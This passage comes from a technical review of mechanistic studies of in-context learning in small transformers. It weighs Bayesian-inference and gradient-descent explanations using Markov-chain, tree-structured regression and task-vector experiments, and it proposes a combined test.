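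Above the lower threshold, networks generalize first and may memorize later. The delay before memorization grows steeply with $M$. Extrapolating this delay gives an upper threshold of about 7,000 chains, beyond which a network should never memorize. Extrapolating the fraction of chains that networks memorize puts the same threshold at about 5,000. In a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the function vector and the depth of the decoder. The bottleneck therefore seems to be retrieving the stored probabilities rather than recognising the chain.

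Wurgaft and colleagues warned that an apparent threshold might only mean that training ended too soon. A limit on capacity would be a real threshold, but both estimates of it are extrapolations. A related experiment points instead to the amount of data per task as the cause. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained networks on three common tasks and many rare ones. When they kept the amount of data per rare task fixed, the transition from memorizing to generalizing disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network wider only delayed the transition.

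Predictions that match the pair-based generalizing predictor do not reveal which circuit produced them. The reduced memorizing circuit cannot form an induction head, yet it approached the same optimal predictions when training included very many chains and the function vector had about 100 numbers, enough for every pair of ten states. A full transformer whose second head could only average uniformly also passed through all four phases once its width reached about 100. (The main networks had a width of 64.)

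Patching could distinguish the two circuits even when their predictions are identical. In an induction circuit, the second head's output describes what follows the donor's current state, so copying it into a recipient in a different state should produce predictions for the donor's state. Copying a function vector that summarizes the whole transition table should instead produce the donor chain's predictions for the recipient's state.

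### Depth as a series of measurements

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied linear regression with a form of linear attention that limits how much information each layer can collect. A layer learns about the hidden vector $w$ through averages over the $N$ examples,

$$\varphi = \frac1N\sum_i y_i\,(u^\top x_i) \approx u^\top(w+\xi),$$

where $u$ is a direction chosen by the layer and $\xi$ is noise with variance $s^2$ in each direction. Each average is therefore a noisy measurement of $w$ along $u$. The theory compares one layer that makes $B$ measurements at once with $B$ layers that make one each.

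If the prior is Gaussian, depth has no advantage. A direction with prior variance $v$ has posterior variance $vs^2/(v+s^2)$ after a measurement, whatever value the measurement gives. Earlier results therefore never change which direction is best to measure next. The best plan is to measure the $B$ directions with the greatest prior variance, and one layer can do this. It does not need feedforward blocks either, because the posterior mean is linear in the measurements. Trained networks with and without depth and feedforward blocks reached about the same loss. (Depth can help with Gaussian priors if the input covariance varies between prompts, but here it was fixed.)

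Depth does help if the result of one measurement determines which measurement is most useful next. To create this situation, Raj and Reddy arranged the coordinates of $w$ in a binary tree. Each possible $w$ corresponds to a path from the root to a leaf. Only the coordinates on the path are nonzero, and the sign of each one gives the direction in which the path turns. A tree with three levels has seven coordinates and eight possible vectors. Measuring the root and its two children reveals only the first two turns, while measuring the root, then the child indicated by its sign, then the grandchild indicated by that child's sign reveals all three.

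A better fixed plan is to measure the sum of each level. Only one coordinate on each level is nonzero, so the sum also reveals the turn, but it includes the noise from every coordinate on that level. In the experiments, which used eight levels and 255 coordinates, noise should hide the turns after about three levels with this plan and after about six with the adaptive one. Knowing three turns leaves about 12% of the variance in $w$ unexplained, and knowing six leaves about 1%. Without noise, one layer could find the whole path from eight sums, so the advantage of depth here depends on noisy measurements as well as the shape of the prior.

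In the deep network, each layer adds its measurement to an internal state, which serves as a function vector. The next feedforward block reads that state and produces the keys for the following layer, and the keys determine what that layer measures. If $V_\ell(\Phi)$ is the lowest expected final loss given the measurements $\Phi$ from the first $\ell$ layers, the ideal choice satisfies

$$V_\ell(\Phi) = \min_u\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\ell+1}(\Phi,\varphi_u)\big].$$

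This is the standard equation for planning a series of experiments. A measurement that does little to reduce the error by itself can still be worth making because it helps choose a better one later.

Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of network with the same total number of measurements. A single layer without feedforward blocks matched the predicted loss of the best linear method. A single layer with feedforward blocks matched the best fixed plan found by numerical search. The deep network beat that plan once the total exceeded about three measurements. It also had more feedforward blocks, but extra processing alone could not explain its advantage, because the fixed plan already assumed ideal use of its measurements. The search covered only some of the possible fixed plans, which leaves a small gap in this argument.

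The deep network still did worse than a simple adaptive strategy that follows the sign of each measurement. Longer prompts and larger feedforward blocks made no meaningful difference. The simple strategy may not be optimal, so the network was at least this far from the best possible predictions.

To test whether the layers adapt, the researchers recorded the keys while the network processed a prompt with one hidden vector. Then, from a chosen layer onward, they inserted these keys into a run with a different hidden vector. The loss rose sharply when the two vectors' paths separated near the root and the patch began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the paths were close together, when the patch began late, or when the donor prompt had the same hidden vector. This is expected if the keys direct measurements along a path, because the wrong branch contains only zeros. A conventional linear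 attention network gave a similar result.

The patch changed the keys but not the function vector that is supposed to select them. A more direct test would reverse the sign of one stored measurement and check whether the next layer then measures the other child.

### How the studies score

| Condition for accepting both accounts | Markov chains | Tree-shaped regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same function as the Bayesian predictor, including on unusual inputs | Mostly met, on familiar and new chains | Partly met, with a remaining gap to the adaptive strategy |
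| Simple mapping to Bayesian quantities | Met for memorization of few chains, not tested for the induction circuit | Not tested by decoding a posterior |
| Interventions change predictions as Bayes' rule implies | Met for the memorizing circuit | Partly met, since only the loss was compared |
| Errors that the mechanism predicts and rivals do not | Partly met, since one-layer networks lacked the pair-based phases | Partly met, since the damage depended on where paths separated |

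The network that memorizes a few chains is the strongest case for several explanations being true of the same network. Its predictions approach the Bayesian ones, its function vector encodes the posterior, and replacing that vector changes the predictions accordingly. But it does not use gradient descent. The first feedforward block receives only a state and its predecessor, so a given transition contributes the same vector whatever the rest of the sequence contains. In gradient descent, the transition's contribution would depend on the error of the current estimate. One could describe the induction circuit's average as a single step of kernel gradient descent from zero, but the circuit has no later step that uses the remaining errors.

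The regression study is more closely connected to gradient descent. The average of $y_ix_i$ is the gradient step from zero weights, and each measurement is one component of it. With a Gaussian prior and enough measurements, multiplying each component by $v/(v+s^2)$ gives the posterior mean. This calculation is then both a preconditioned gradient step and an exact Bayesian estimate.

With the tree-shaped prior, the connection between Bayesian inference and gradient descent is weaker. Each layer reads another component of the same initial gradient, which the posterior helps determine, and does not recompute the gradient at a new estimate. Recomputing it would not help in the long prompts that the theory assumes, since one full gradient step already reaches the least squares solution when all inputs have equal variance. Raj and Reddy describe their work as progress towards bridging the Bayesian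 and gradient descent accounts, but it connects posterior inference to the information in a gradient and not to the repeated corrections that make up gradient descent.

### Setting the posterior directly

Yan and colleagues intervened more exactly on a posterior. They trained small transformers on three tasks at a time, using dice, linear regression or Markov chains. For each task, they calculated a task vector, the average activation for that task minus the overall average. Middle-layer activations were close to a weighted mixture of the three vectors, with weights that closely followed the exact posterior over the tasks.

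They then replaced those weights with randomly chosen ones and calculated what a predictor with that posterior should output. The intervention reduced the KL divergence between the network's output and this target from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Assigning the weights to the wrong task vectors did not work, so the effect depended on which vector represented which task.

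In networks trained on many additional rare tasks, the memorizing and generalizing strategies used nearly separate parts of the activations. Removing the part that contained the task vectors erased most or all of the benefit of context on the common tasks but at most 13% of it on new tasks. Removing another part erased 85 to nearly 100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on common ones. Yan and colleagues had searched for this second part using data from rare tasks, so its large effect on new tasks is less surprising than its small effect on common ones. One network can therefore contain both strategies, and a single label for the whole network may be wrong. However, Yan and colleagues did not compare the steered networks with gradient descent or other algorithms that could produce the same mixture.

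### A stronger test

A stronger test would make all the checks on one network, using a prior for which the accounts predict different outputs. The earlier regression problem, in which a single weight is either 1 or 2 with equal probability, would be enough. With a noise variance of 1, the log-odds in favour of 2 and the posterior mean are

$$G = \sum_i x_i\,(y_i - 1.5\,x_i), \qquad \hat w = 1+\frac{1}{1+e^{-G}} .$$

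$G$ sums errors times inputs, so it is also the direction of a gradient step from a starting weight of 1.5. Finding $G$ in the activations would therefore support both accounts. Bayesian inference only has to pass $G$ through a fixed curve, whereas gradient descent moves the weight and then recomputes the errors.

Researchers should write down the rival algorithms and their predictions before training. For example:

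| Algorithm | One example, (1, 2) | 20 examples with input 1 and average output 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| Ridge regression with the same prior mean and variance | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| Gradient descent on squared error from 1.5, without overshooting | 1.50 to 2.00 | 1.50 to 1.60 |
| Choosing the weight that fits better | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The short prompt hardly distinguishes the posterior mean from ridge regression, but the long one does. The long prompt is also not very unusual, because a true weight of 2 produces an average of 1.6 or less about 4% of the time. Gradient descent on some other loss could still end at 1.88, so the test also needs interventions.

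The network should output a whole distribution, as in the regression experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which divided the range of outputs into 41 bins. If $p$ is the posterior probability that the weight is 2, the prediction for a query of 3 has mean $3(1+p)$ and variance $1+9p(1-p)$. Changing the internal value of $G$ from 2 to 0 should lower the mean from 5.64 to 4.5 and raise the variance from 1.94 to 3.25. If only the mean changes, the edited quantity is probably a best estimate, not a posterior.

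Mohammadpour and Franke applied the same principle by checking two predictions after a single edit. The predictions stayed closest to the relation Bayes' rule requires when the child variable depended strongly on its parent.

The earlier test for gradient descent, which overwrites the current estimate and measures the next update, also works here. In the prompt with 20 examples, a gradient step of size $\eta$ would add $12\eta$ to an estimate of 1 and subtract $8\eta$ from an estimate of 2. The size of the update matters because a later layer could also undo the edit without gradient descent, by recomputing the answer from the examples.

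A partial swap could then show how the network stores the evidence. A prompt of 20 examples with input 1 and an average output of 1.6 gives $G=2$, as does a prompt of 40 examples with input 1 and an average output of 1.55. If the network stores $\sum x_iy_i$ and $\sum x_i^2$ separately, copying only the first sum from the longer prompt into the shorter one should raise the estimated weight from 1.88 to almost 2. If it stores only $G$, swapping the stored value cannot have an effect, because it is the same for both prompts.

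Researchers should run the same tests on an untrained network and on one trained with a Gaussian prior of mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, for which ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer. They could also estimate the network's posterior without a probe by using its generated continuations, as Aswadi and colleagues did for Markov chains. They should repeat the test from many random starting weights and score each network separately, because the same data and architecture produced different circuits with 94 Markov chains, and an average over such networks might describe none of them.
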